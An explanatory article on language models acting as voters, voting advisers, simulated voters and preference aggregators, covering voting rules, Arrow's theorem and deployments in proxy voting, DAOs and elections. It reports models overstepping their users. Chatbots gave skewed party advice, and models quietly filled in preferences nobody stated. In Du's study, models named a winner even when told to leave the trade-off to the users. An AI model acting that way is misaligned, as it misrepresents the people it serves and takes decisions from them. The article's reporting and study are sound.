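# Language models as voters and preference aggregators: how they are used and what can go wrong

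## Ballots, voting rules and the parts a language model can play

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to text from a person or another program. If someone asks it to pick from a list of options or rank them, they can count the reply as a vote. People do this to have a program vote in their place, to guess how a population would vote, or to choose the best of several machine-written answers. The practice combines language model engineering with social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many opinions into one decision, which goes back to the eighteenth-century Frenchmen Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet.

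A ballot is whatever a voter submits, such as one choice, a ranking or a set of approved options. A voting rule is the procedure that turns all the ballots into a result, including what happens in a tie. A model voter is a language model whose output counts as a ballot. One ballot can change a result that binds many people, so a model's mistake in casting it can harm people who never used the model.

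### Four parts

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) lists five roles for models: taking part in group decisions, simulating voters, advising voters, combining preferences and choosing among the outputs of other systems. Advising a voter and voting in that voter's place count as one role here because in both the model works out a ballot for a particular person, which leaves four roles.

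A delegate casts or recommends a ballot on behalf of a particular person or organisation. For example, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, whose work is the basis of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), built "digital twins" of individual voters from data collected in an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election.

A simulated voter is a language model that answers a poll or study as a person with given traits would. Hamilton trained nine models to stand in for the judges of the US Supreme Court, and they predicted the judgments in 96 real cases better than chance, according to *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024).

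A judge of candidate outputs votes on which of several answers is best. Zhao and colleagues had groups of models rank the possible answers to multiple-choice exam questions and took the winner as the group's answer. (There the answers came with the question, but the vote works the same way when models have written them.)

An aggregator combines the ballots. A few lines of code are usually enough, but a model can also do this. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave models two users' ratings of five options and asked for one recommendation to suit both.

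Whether a model is a delegate or a simulated voter depends on how its output is used. A digital twin that predicts its owner's vote for a study is a simulated voter. If someone casts the same prediction as a ballot, the twin becomes a delegate, and its errors count in a decision that binds people. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI representatives, each set up from a person's views, act as delegates by deliberating for people who are not there.

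### What the vote is for

Some votes settle what a group wants, as when nine colleagues choose where to have lunch, and no fact about restaurants could prove the result wrong. Others are meant to find a correct answer, as when nine models vote on a chemistry question, and even a unanimous result can be wrong. Political philosophers have long argued over which of these purposes democracy serves. In List and Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* (2001), "procedural" democrats hold that an outcome is right because a proper procedure produced it, while "epistemic" democrats hold that a right outcome exists beforehand and that voting is a way of tracking it.

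A failure means something different in each case. Suppose a delegate's owner wants noodles, but the delegate votes for fish because it read that the fish place is better. If the group is deciding what it wants, the delegate has misrepresented its owner, even if what it read is true. Suppose instead that a judge of candidate outputs accurately reports which of two proofs it rates higher, but its rating is mistaken. The ballot misrepresents nobody, but it still fails because it makes the wrong proof more likely to win. Many real decisions involve both preferences and facts. A vote on a town budget depends partly on what people care about and partly on what a bridge will cost, so a delegate that overrides its owner's view of the bridge without saying so may be helping or overstepping.

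Stated preferences sometimes do not settle what people want, and a model should then say so. Accuracy scores on ordinary questions would not reveal a failure to do this. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an open model, OSS-120B, on matched questions, some answerable from the stated preferences and some not. Accuracy was far lower on the unanswerable questions, and close to zero in several settings. In one task, the models were given a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer, when the ranking did not determine the answer. All four nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held twenty. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

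Newer models have since replaced these four, so the rates may have changed. Hosseini and colleagues tried adding "not enough information" as an answer choice, which helped on some tasks. But on one of them, it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that option when the answer did follow from the information given. Either mistake harms a group decision, because guessing gives someone a preference they never stated and abstaining needlessly omits one they did state.

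When there are only two options, the two aims rarely conflict. List and Goodin observe that procedural democrats of nearly every kind favour majority voting, and so do epistemic democrats, since majorities can find correct answers under conditions set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method for two options that treats voters alike, treats options alike, respects unanimity and lets any gain in support break a tie. With three or more options, this agreement ends and someone has to choose a voting rule.

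### Five voting rules

Plurality is the voting rule most people know. Each voter names one option, which gets one point, and the option with the most points wins, even without a majority.

In the Borda count, each ballot ranks all *m* options. The option in position *r* gets *m* − *r* points, so first place gets *m* − 1 and last place gets 0. The option with the highest total across all ballots wins.

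Approval voting lets each voter mark as many options as they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. A ranking does not show which options a voter finds acceptable, so two voters with the same ranking can sincerely submit different ballots. For their tests of model voters, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues defined a sincere ballot as approval of the top half of the voter's ranking, rounded up.

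Instant-runoff voting, also known as ranked-choice voting or the Hare rule, counts rankings in rounds. Each ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining option. An option with more than half the ballots wins. Otherwise, the option with the fewest ballots drops out, each of those ballots goes to its next remaining choice, and the count starts again.

Copeland's rule compares the options two at a time. In each pair, the option that more voters rank higher earns one point, and an even split gives both half a point. The option with the most points wins. An option that beats every other one-on-one is called a Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, which none of the other four rules guarantees.

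All five can end in a tie, and how a tie is handled is part of the rule. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues fix an order of priority among the options before the vote. The tied option highest in that order wins. In an instant runoff, when two options tie for last place, the one lower in the order drops out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* instead defines the instant runoff as removing every option tied for last at once. Two instant runoff programs could therefore return different winners from the same ballots.

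In general, there is no neutral way to break ties. If three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each option is first once, second once and last once, so any rule that names a single winner must favour a particular voter or option. An even number of voters creates a similar problem with just two options. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, look for two-option rules that never tie and still give every voter equal influence. Simple majority is such a rule when the number of voters is odd, but rules that work for even numbers are hard to identify.

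### One set of ballots, three winners

Nine voters rank three options:

- four voters: A, B, C
- three voters: C, B, A
- two voters: B, C, A

Plurality looks only at first places. A has 4, C has 3 and B has 2, so A wins.

In an instant runoff, no candidate starts with the five votes needed for a majority. B has the fewest first-place votes and drops out. Both of its ballots list C next, so C beats A 5 to 4.

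The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. A gets 8 points, all from its four supporters. C also gets 8, with 6 from the voters who put it first and 2 from those who put it second. B wins with 11, with 4 from its two supporters and 7 from the other voters, who all put it second.

B also wins under Copeland's rule. Five of the nine voters prefer B to A and six prefer it to C, so B wins both its contests and scores 2. C beats A by 5 to 4 and scores 1. A, the plurality winner, loses to both alternatives and scores 0.

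Approval voting can produce any of the three winners from these rankings, even when every ballot is sincere, depending on how many options each voter approves. If all nine approve only their first choice, A wins, as under plurality. If all approve their top two, B wins with 9 approvals, against 5 for C and 4 for A. If the two B supporters also approve C while everyone else approves only their first choice, C wins with 5.

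Without one of A's four supporters, A and C tie under plurality with 3 votes each. An alphabetical tie-break then elects A, and a reverse alphabetical one elects C.

An example like this one is built to make the rules disagree, and they may disagree less in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues analysed ballots from a variety of real elections and found that plurality, Borda and the pairwise methods often agreed perfectly. But those electorates were human and usually much larger than a panel of models. The designers of model panels had also given the voting rule little thought, at least in the early years. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems in which several models work together and found that most either let one model decide or used plurality.

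### Arrow's theorem

It would be convenient if one rule were simply the best. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 what a good procedure for combining rankings would have to do, and proved that with three or more options no procedure can do all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the requirements as five conditions:

- The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
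- It always produces a group ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single voter's strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others think.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. This is the "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

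Each condition looks modest. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except the ban on circles. With the three voters in the tie example above, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

The Borda count never goes in a circle, but it breaks independence, and the nine voters can show how. Let A's four supporters change their minds about B and C, so that they now rank A, C, B. Nobody has changed their view of A against B. Yet the scores become 12 for C, 8 for A and 7 for B, and A, which had been three points behind B, is now ahead of it. Plurality has the same weakness. If the two voters who rank B first move C above it, C overtakes A by 5 to 4, though no voter has changed their view of C against A. (Those two voters prefer C to A, so they would gain by submitting such a ballot even if B were still their favourite; strategic ballots can pay.)

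The theorem shows that the conditions cannot all be met at once, but not which one to give up, and Arrow himself called them "value judgments". Independence is the most criticized. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that in the 2000 US presidential election, it would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare Al Gore and George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot and therefore relevant. Iain McLean replies that a rule without independence is grossly open to manipulation. They disagree about what a voting rule should protect, and neither has made a mathematical error.

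Another way out is to stop requiring a procedure to handle every combination of rankings. For example, A, B and C could be a low, a medium and a high budget, with each of the nine voters having a favourite level and liking budgets less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority contests never form a cycle, and the winner is the middle voter's favourite, which here is B. The case for Copeland's rule is therefore good when the options lie along one line, but weaker when a group is choosing among a bridge, a school and a tax cut. Voters can also submit grades instead of rankings, which takes the problem outside Arrow's framework, but then somebody has to decide whether to use the average, middle or lowest grade.

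If the aim is a correct answer, a voting rule is judged by how often it selects that answer. By that test, the choice of rule may matter little in a large electorate. In List and Goodin's calculations, even plurality did almost as well as the other common rules once there were more than about fifty voters, but many panels of models are far smaller.

A model that aggregates preferences may also choose the rule for doing so. Du built cases in which two users rate the options and two reasonable rules pick different winners. One rule picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest. An option rated 10 and 3 beats one rated 6 and 6 under the first rule but loses under the second. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus all applied either rule perfectly when told which to use. When not told who should decide how to weigh the two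 users, they named a winner in 93 to 98 per cent of cases, and they differed in how often they favoured each rule's winner. When explicitly asked to leave the trade-off to the users, GPT-5.6 Sol named a winner in one of 1,200 cases, and the other two models never did in 1,200 cases each.

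## Where language models vote now, and why they are asked to

Many voters have little attention to spare for voting. The financial columnist Matt Levine points out in *The AI Will Vote the Shares* (2026) that someone who owns shares in many companies gets hundreds of questions to vote on each year. Almost none of these questions affects that person's wealth, and one small vote is very unlikely to change what a company does.

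Turnout is also poor in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run by the recorded votes of people who hold their digital tokens. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues note in *DAO-AI* (2025) that it often falls well below 10 per cent of eligible members. Event Horizon, a company that runs voting agents for DAOs, blames the effort involved. A conscientious member has to read dozens of forum comments on each round of proposals, sit through hours of video calls and then sign two separate votes, usually with too few tokens to affect the result.

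The problem for large investors is instead the number of votes, because they vote on nearly everything. J.P. Morgan Asset Management voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 company meetings in 2025, according to its *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). It had 31 specialists for this work, or one for about every 3,250 proposals, though its investment staff also help.

A language model can read all of that material at little cost. Brian Daly, who directs the Division of Investment Management at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described an AI agent that could check hundreds of company filings against an investor's stated values and draft recommendations "pretty much, for free". He said this in a speech on 8 January 2026, which the SEC published as *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*.

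A voter with too many votes to handle can also abstain, so workload alone does not justify using a model. In the same speech, Daly asked why a fund manager who needs extensive outside help to vote is voting at all. He thought that not voting might be better for funds that simply track an index or follow a formula. The case for a model is stronger when the vote is worth casting and the voter would otherwise cast it badly or not at all.

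The uses below run from those where a person makes the final choice to those where a model submits the ballot itself.

### Chatbots that advise voters

A chatbot that suggests a party has the least authority, because the voter still fills in the ballot, but it can reach many voters. Erikson reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (2026) that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to use chatbot advice in the parliamentary election of October 2025. Before the British local elections of May 2026, nearly 5 per cent of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to doing so.

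The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice shortly before the 2025 election. It compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match a voter's opinions to party positions. Although the outgoing parliament had 15 parties, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases. One chatbot did so in more than 80 per cent (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). Dutch News reported in *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) that the chatbots tended to turn a preference for any right-wing party into a recommendation for the PVV, and a preference for any left-wing party into one for GroenLinks-PvdA.

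The 56 per cent figure is too high whether the test voters' views were spread evenly over the 15 parties in parliament or matched the electorate's, but the size of the skew differs. With an even spread, an accurate adviser would name those two parties about 13 per cent of the time. If the views matched the electorate's, it would name them more often, since polls gave them just over a third of the vote, according to torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*.

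Better evidence comes from cases with a known right answer. The chatbots almost never recommended some parties, including the centre-right CDA, even when the voter's positions matched that party's perfectly, according to a summary of the findings by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. The authority did not think anyone had built the bias in on purpose, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). In a follow-up on the municipal elections of March 2026, the authority found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Erikson links this to the models having little information about local parties.

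In Spain, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia wrote 61 prompts based on the public's main concerns, such as which party to vote for if housing matters most. Between 9 and 11 January 2026, they put each prompt to five assistants in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, for a total of 1,220 queries. Every query explicitly asked for a party. ChatGPT recommended one in 43.2 per cent of cases and Grok in 35.8 per cent, according to the university's *Can AI decide how I vote?*. Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot refused more than 90 per cent of the time.

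When the assistants did choose a party, they most often chose the Socialist party (PSOE), on every platform and in every language. The conservative People's Party came up in 96.3 per cent of answers but was recommended far less often. Answers to queries in Catalan mentioned an average of 4.78 parties, compared with 3.82 for queries in Spanish. Regional parties appeared more often when the query was in their region's language.

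The Spanish results show a consistent lean, but they do not show which recommendations were wrong. A voter who names housing as a concern might want rent controls or fewer limits on building, and different parties offer each. The question does not contain enough information to pick a party, so an assistant that picks one has supplied the missing opinion itself. Hosseini and colleagues found the same failure when they asked models about preferences that nobody had stated. Errors were easier to identify in the Dutch test because it included voters whose best match was known.

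Voters can ignore any of this advice, but that gives them limited protection, because a CDA supporter who is told to vote PVV may not know that a better match exists. Refusing to advise, as three of the assistants in Spain mostly did, avoids the skew but also withholds help that some voters could use. Erikson points out that the older online tools mainly attract educated people who already follow politics, and that chatbots could help the rest. Brazil's electoral court nonetheless banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026.

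### Proxy IQ and the votes of fund managers

Fund managers vote on behalf of the people whose money they invest, which is called proxy voting. For years, many managers have relied on two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, for research and recommendations. By 2024 the two firms together had about 97 per cent of the market, according to Banking Dive.

In January 2026 JPMorgan announced that it would replace outside proxy advisers with an in-house AI platform, Proxy IQ, for votes at US companies. The platform would manage the votes, analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers, according to a memo obtained by the Wall Street Journal and quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown in *New Proxy Advisor Developments* (2026). JPMorgan called itself the first major investment firm to stop using outside advisers entirely for its US voting.

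That wording makes the change sound more sudden than it was. JPMorgan's investment teams had already stopped seeing the advisers' recommendations a season earlier, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's stewardship report. They still had the advisers' research and data. Since 1 April 2026 the firm has stopped using those too in the United States, except where it has a conflict of interest or a rule requires it to hand the vote to someone else.

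The stewardship report also gives AI a smaller role than the memo does. In the report, AI helps to assess filings, collect data and summarise research, while stewardship specialists and investment professionals work out the votes together under the firm's published guidelines. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Stewardship Conflicts of Interest Policy*, a portfolio team or specialist can recommend departing from a guideline, and a proxy administrator reviews the recommendation and sends it to a committee if necessary. The firm considers some subjects, such as executive pay and shareholder proposals on social or environmental matters, case by case.

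The 2025 voting record shows people using this discretion. JPMorgan voted some of its shares one way and some the other on 2,198 proposals. Before the vote on a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion for Tesla's chief executive, its staff met with the company four times and raised concerns that the plan would dilute other shareholders. They voted in favour only after a long internal argument.

Staff cannot do that 100,000 times a year. On a routine proposal, a portfolio manager may see little besides the summary, and whoever writes it has a good deal of influence over the vote. Daly made a similar complaint about the old advisers. Fund managers could always override their recommendations, he said, but "we all know how much effort it takes" to override a default. The same would be true of a model's default. One way to test this would be to count how often managers depart from Proxy IQ's recommendations,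 but the published totals for 2025 can't be used because they predate the full switch.

Daly supported using AI here, provided that agents are trained, people review their output, and fund managers consider transparency, auditability and their legal duty to clients. Done properly, he said, AI "enhances—not replaces—human judgment". He was giving his own views, not announcing a rule. In late July 2026 SEC staff were still working on proxy voting policy, according to Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026).

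Some critics worry more about who owns the platform than about its accuracy. Richard Torrenzano argues in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (2026) that JPMorgan may be replacing the old gatekeepers with itself. His concern has some merit, although a mistake by Proxy IQ affects only the shares JPMorgan votes, while a mistake by ISS could affect every fund manager that followed its advice. That is still a lot of shares, since JPMorgan managed about $1.3 trillion in equities at the end of 2025.

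### A model on a board of directors

On paper, an AI system at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has gone further than Proxy IQ. SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the fund's board of directors on 26 September 2025. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes it as an independent digital member "with voting rights". The system uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and draws on the fund's internal documents, including board decisions since 2008. SKAI took part in its first meeting on 17 October, which the prime minister chaired, and in six of the seven meetings held while it was on the board that year.

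There is little evidence that SKAI acts as a voter. The attendance table in Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* shows which meetings SKAI joined but not how it voted. Elsewhere the fund describes a tool for the other directors. In its account of the board's work, AI processes information and prepares recommendations, and Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* presents SKAI as a platform that improves analysis and continuity. It is also doubtful that SKAI should be called "independent", because the fund counts four independent directors on its board of eight, and all four are people.

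If SKAI does vote, the seven human directors can nearly always outvote it. Under a simple majority with everyone voting, its vote could matter only when the others split four to three, and even then it could only produce a tie. The government is the fund's sole shareholder and, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, decides who sits on the board.

SKAI also differs from a chatbot adviser or Proxy IQ because it has no particular person or client whose wishes it is supposed to follow. A director is meant to judge what is good for the organisation, so checking SKAI's vote would mean asking whether the decision was good. That is difficult when the only public record is of attendance.

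### Agents that cast ballots in DAOs

DAOs have gone furthest in letting models submit ballots, partly because their votes already run on software. Event Horizon's agents vote in several of them, including the one that governs Arbitrum, a network that makes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain cheaper. A user tells an agent in conversation what they care about. The agent reads the proposals and forum discussions, votes, and tells the user its reasons.

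In the first couple of weeks, users created more than 120 agents. Event Horizon wrote that turnout in its voting pool rose from about 30 to over 100 and that it expected more than 1,000 agents within months. These figures count agents that voted, so they do not show that more people were following the proposals.

They are also a poor guide to voting power. In a DAO, votes usually count in proportion to tokens, and most of Event Horizon's users have few. The company works around this with a shared pool of votes. A reply in the forum thread *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO* describes the project as funded by the DAO, with votes delegated to it from the DAO's treasury. Event Horizon's update does not give the pool's size, so the agents' share of Arbitrum's total vote is unclear. Adding agents does not enlarge the pool, but only increases the number of agents that help decide how its votes are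 cast.

Three parties can step in. Users can override their agent at any time, but only by telling it how to vote, because every ballot now passes through an agent. Event Horizon can freeze agents it finds suspicious, and it has access to all the chat logs. A group called the MSS can veto the pool's vote, and the company planned to extend the veto period to 22 hours after the pool's voting closes.

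Event Horizon tightened its control after an attack that it believed came from one person using many accounts to sway the pool. It acknowledged that this meant more centralisation, but argued that nobody had paid for these votes or was entitled to them. That may be a reasonable trade for a subsidised pool, but the user has the final say only for as long as the company allows it.

The company's main argument is that 1,000 agents representing 1,000 people with 95 per cent accuracy are better than ten people representing themselves perfectly. The 95 per cent is hypothetical, and real delegates may not reach it. The argument also assumes that the agents' errors don't favour one side. If the agents get 50 ballots wrong, the mistakes mostly cancel out when they fall evenly on both sides, but can decide a close vote when they all lean the same way, as the Dutch chatbots' errors tended to.

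Event Horizon proposes to check accuracy by asking users after votes and by assuming that people who keep their agent are satisfied with it. The second check is weak because the company built the service for people who do not want to follow governance, and someone who has stopped paying attention will keep a bad agent as readily as a good one.

Other designs had no voting power yet when their backers described them. The NEAR Foundation, which supports another blockchain, planned "digital twins" that would vote for DAO members. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed personal agents that would infer their owner's preferences, vote accordingly, and ask the owner when unsure about an important issue.

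### How often an agent agrees with the result

Capponi and colleagues ran a much larger test of how an agent would vote in DAOs, without casting any real votes. They collected 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Arbitrum, and had an agent choose an option on each. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It could look up the proposal, the forum discussion, similar past proposals, market data and the votes cast so far. They told it to choose the option that would most help the organisation's long-term growth.

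The agent's choice matched the final result in 92.5 per cent of cases. Human voters who had voted at least five times sided with the winner 76.6 per cent of the time on average. Capponi and colleagues take this as support for using such an agent in place of the average voter.

To judge the 92.5 per cent, it helps to imagine a voter who reads nothing and approves every proposal. That voter's agreement rate would simply be the share of proposals that pass. Capponi and colleagues do not report that share, so an exact comparison is impossible, but their other figures suggest that most of these votes were easy to call. On average the winning option had 94 per cent of the voting power behind it, and in half of all cases it had about 99 per cent or more. The agent's success also depended heavily on the kind of proposal:

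| Kind of proposal | Number | Human voters agreeing with result | Agent agreeing with result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change called for | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Three or more options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Three or more options, no change called for | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Three-quarters of the proposals are in the first row, where the agent was almost never on the losing side and people rarely were. That row raises the overall average. In the two rows where no change was called for, the agent did slightly better than people in one and worse in the other.

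The running tally is another reason for caution, because in the main test the agent chose at the final stage of voting and could see which option was ahead. A program that copied the leader at that point would have matched nearly every result. Capponi and colleagues also tested the agent at the point when each proposal opened, with no tally or discussion to read, and agreement fell only to 91.7 per cent, so the agent was not just copying. But it also did nearly as well without the debate as with it, as one would expect if most outcomes were predictable from the proposal itself.

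Close votes are a better test. On the 156 proposals where the winner had no more than 60 per cent of the voting power, the agent matched the result 54.2 per cent of the time. On those with two options it matched 58.1 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Capponi and colleagues write that the agent keeps its advantage over typical voters in these close votes, but they give no human figure for them. Even over the full set of proposals, the advantage depends on the measure, and by one of their other averages the agent scored 91.2 per cent and human voters 90.8.

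In the contested votes, on average, 66.8 per cent of individual voters had made the same choice as the agent, but these voters held only 45.3 per cent of the voting power. The agent's choices were closer to those of the many small holders than to those of the few large ones. A newer model might well do better than GPT-4o mini on contested votes, but it would need to be tested on them separately, because they make up less than 5 per cent of the total and hardly affect the overall figure.

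Using agreement as the measure has a more basic problem. A token holder who opposes a popular proposal needs a delegate that votes against it, but every such vote would lower the delegate's score, even though the delegate is doing what the holder wants. The agent in this study had no owner and no information about anyone's preferences, so its 92.5 per cent agreement cannot show how well it would represent an owner.

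## How closely a model's ballot matches the person it stands for

A fair test of a delegate requires its owner's ballot, which Capponi and colleagues did not have. Other researchers have used elections in which voters also answered a survey. They give a model one voter's survey answers, ask it to vote, and compare its ballot with the one the voter cast or reported casting.

### From a person to a ballot

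A researcher collects facts about a person from a survey, an interview or things the person has said. A program then writes a prompt that includes some of those facts, lists the options and explains what a valid ballot looks like. The program extracts the ballot from the model's reply. The steps are the same for a delegate and a simulated voter.

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) simulates voters in the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. One of its prompts describes a 43-year-old man in a village of fewer than 1,000 people in the Beroun district. He has a full-time job, a middling income and little interest in politics. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence about which party he voted for. The model gives a probability that he voted and a probability for each party.

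The survey had more than 130 questions, but the prompt used only ten of the answers. Neruda and colleagues left out opinions on NATO and the war in Ukraine to see how much a person's background alone could predict. If two people give the same ten answers, they get the same prompt and so the same prediction, even if they voted for opposing parties.

Putting answers into words loses more information. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) turned students' numerical ratings into phrases such as "a strong preference for transport". Information about the options was lost too, because the ballot gave only each project's name, district, category and cost, while a student from Zurich might know the street in question.

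The model fills gaps in a voter's description with its own assumptions. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4 only that it was a university student in Zurich, it voted heavily for transport projects, especially bicycle lanes. The real students did not favor these projects as strongly.

### Right totals from wrong ballots

Suppose 100 voters split evenly between two parties, and a model picks the wrong party for ten voters on each side. Its total is right because the errors cancel, even though it has misrepresented a fifth of the voters. This may not matter to a pollster who only wants the total, but if the model casts ballots on the voters' behalf, 20 people's votes go to the wrong party.

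Many simulations report only totals. *FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) created 1,000 simulated voters for each of seven swing states in the 2024 US presidential election. The simulation matched the winner in six states and missed Nevada, where it put Kamala Harris ahead by 0.17 points. The voter profiles came from population statistics rather than real individuals, so there were no individual ballots to check.

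Checking whether a simulation picks the right winner is also a crude test of its vote totals. When Zhou and colleagues added education to the profiles in a trial run on the 2020 election, the simulated vote shares moved further from the real ones in five of the six states they tried, including Wisconsin, by their own figures. In Georgia the error grew from 4.5 points to 7.9. They took the change as a clear gain in accuracy because the simulation now got Wisconsin's winner right.

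Neruda and colleagues instead compared the models' vote shares with the official Czech result, and the two were close on average. They assumed only that errors in the individual predictions might cancel out, not that each prediction was accurate. All four models had been trained on text written after the election, so they could have been reproducing the known result. To gauge this, the researchers asked the same models about the election without describing a voter.

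### Students and models in Zurich

Yang and colleagues made one of the first detailed comparisons of models' votes with individual people's ballots. In an earlier experiment in participatory budgeting, where residents choose projects for a public budget, 180 students had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 city projects. The researchers had 180 copies of GPT-4 Turbo and 180 of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, vote on the same list. Both models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies have looked for the same problems.

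The similarity score for two ballots is the number of projects on both divided by the number on at least one. Two five-project ballots with two projects in common score 2/8, or 0.25. A ballot of five projects picked at random would score about 0.13 on average.

| | Match with individual voter | Match with the students' overall ranking |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, no personal description | 0.14 | −0.04 |
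| LLaMA-2, with description | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4, no personal description | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, with description | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The last column uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without a description, LLaMA-2 scored close to chance on both measures. GPT-4 with a description had the best result, sharing a little over two projects in five with the student it stood for.

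The descriptions also caused a new error, as GPT-4 stuck to the stated interests much more closely than the students did. Students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and spread the rest more widely. A student who likes transport may still vote for a park that would help somebody else, but a prompt that mentions only transport gives the model little basis for doing so.

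The order of the list mattered as well. When Yang and colleagues reversed it, the tau between LLaMA-2's new overall ranking of the projects and its earlier one was −0.2. GPT-4 was less affected by a reversed list, but when the projects kept their places and only their ID numbers were reversed, some of its lowest-ranked projects rose to the top. The models did not simply favour the projects listed first. When asked, they gave a plausible explanation for each ballot, so a person checking ballots one at a time would probably have missed the problem. The students all saw the same order, so there is no human figure for comparison.

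The models' ballots were also more alike than the students'. When voters could approve as many projects as they wished, students approved anything from two to all 24, while LLaMA-2 usually approved about seven and GPT-4 about five. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the average difference between GPT-4's ballots from 0.44 to 0.67 and barely reduced their match with the students' overall ranking, from 0.39 to 0.37. However, this added variety is random and need not reflect differences between people. Asking the models to reason about their interests before voting made no significant difference to accuracy.

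### Five real votes, replayed 363 times

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras ran a much larger test in *Generative AI voting* (2024; journal version February 2026), with more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 elections. The elections replay five sets of real ballots and survey choices with different models, voter descriptions, ballot formats and voting rules. Three sets come from the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The other two come from a 2023 participatory budgeting campaign in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents had 50,000 francs to spend. One is the actual vote on 33 projects, and the other is an earlier survey about five hypothetical projects.

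Majumdar and colleagues score a model's ballot by comparing options two at a time. Where the voter placed one project above another, they check whether the model's ballot did the same. On average the models matched individual voters as follows:

| Vote | Options | Match with individual voters |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau actual vote | 33 | 5.7% |

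The percentages in the table are shares of matching pairs. They equal the share of identical ballots only in the US elections, where there is only one pair to compare. A random guess at a voter's single favourite would be right half the time with two options, a fifth of the time with five, and 3 per cent of the time with 33, so some of the fall in the table is due to the longer list. Guessing does better when voters approve several options. If a voter approves two of five projects and a model picks two at random, the model's ballot will match 30 per cent of the voter's pairs on average. The 28 per cent in the Aarau survey may therefore be little better than chance.

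The US figure is also less impressive than it looks because the survey recorded each voter's ideology and whether they considered themselves a Democrat, a Republican or an independent, which is a very strong clue in a two-party race. No answer in the Aarau survey predicted as well whether someone would want a project such as a children's disco or a public herb garden. The most useful information in that survey was which kinds of project a person supported. Leaving it out lowered the match by 18.1 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for leaving out political interests.

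GPT-4o mini was the best of the six language models at predicting individual ballots. A conventional neural network trained to predict ballots from the same personal traits did slightly better than the language models, by 1.7 per cent on individual ballots and 2.9 per cent on results. The language models were not trained on these votes, which gave the neural network an advantage. Still, an organisation that already holds its members' past ballots might do as well with a cheaper and simpler program.

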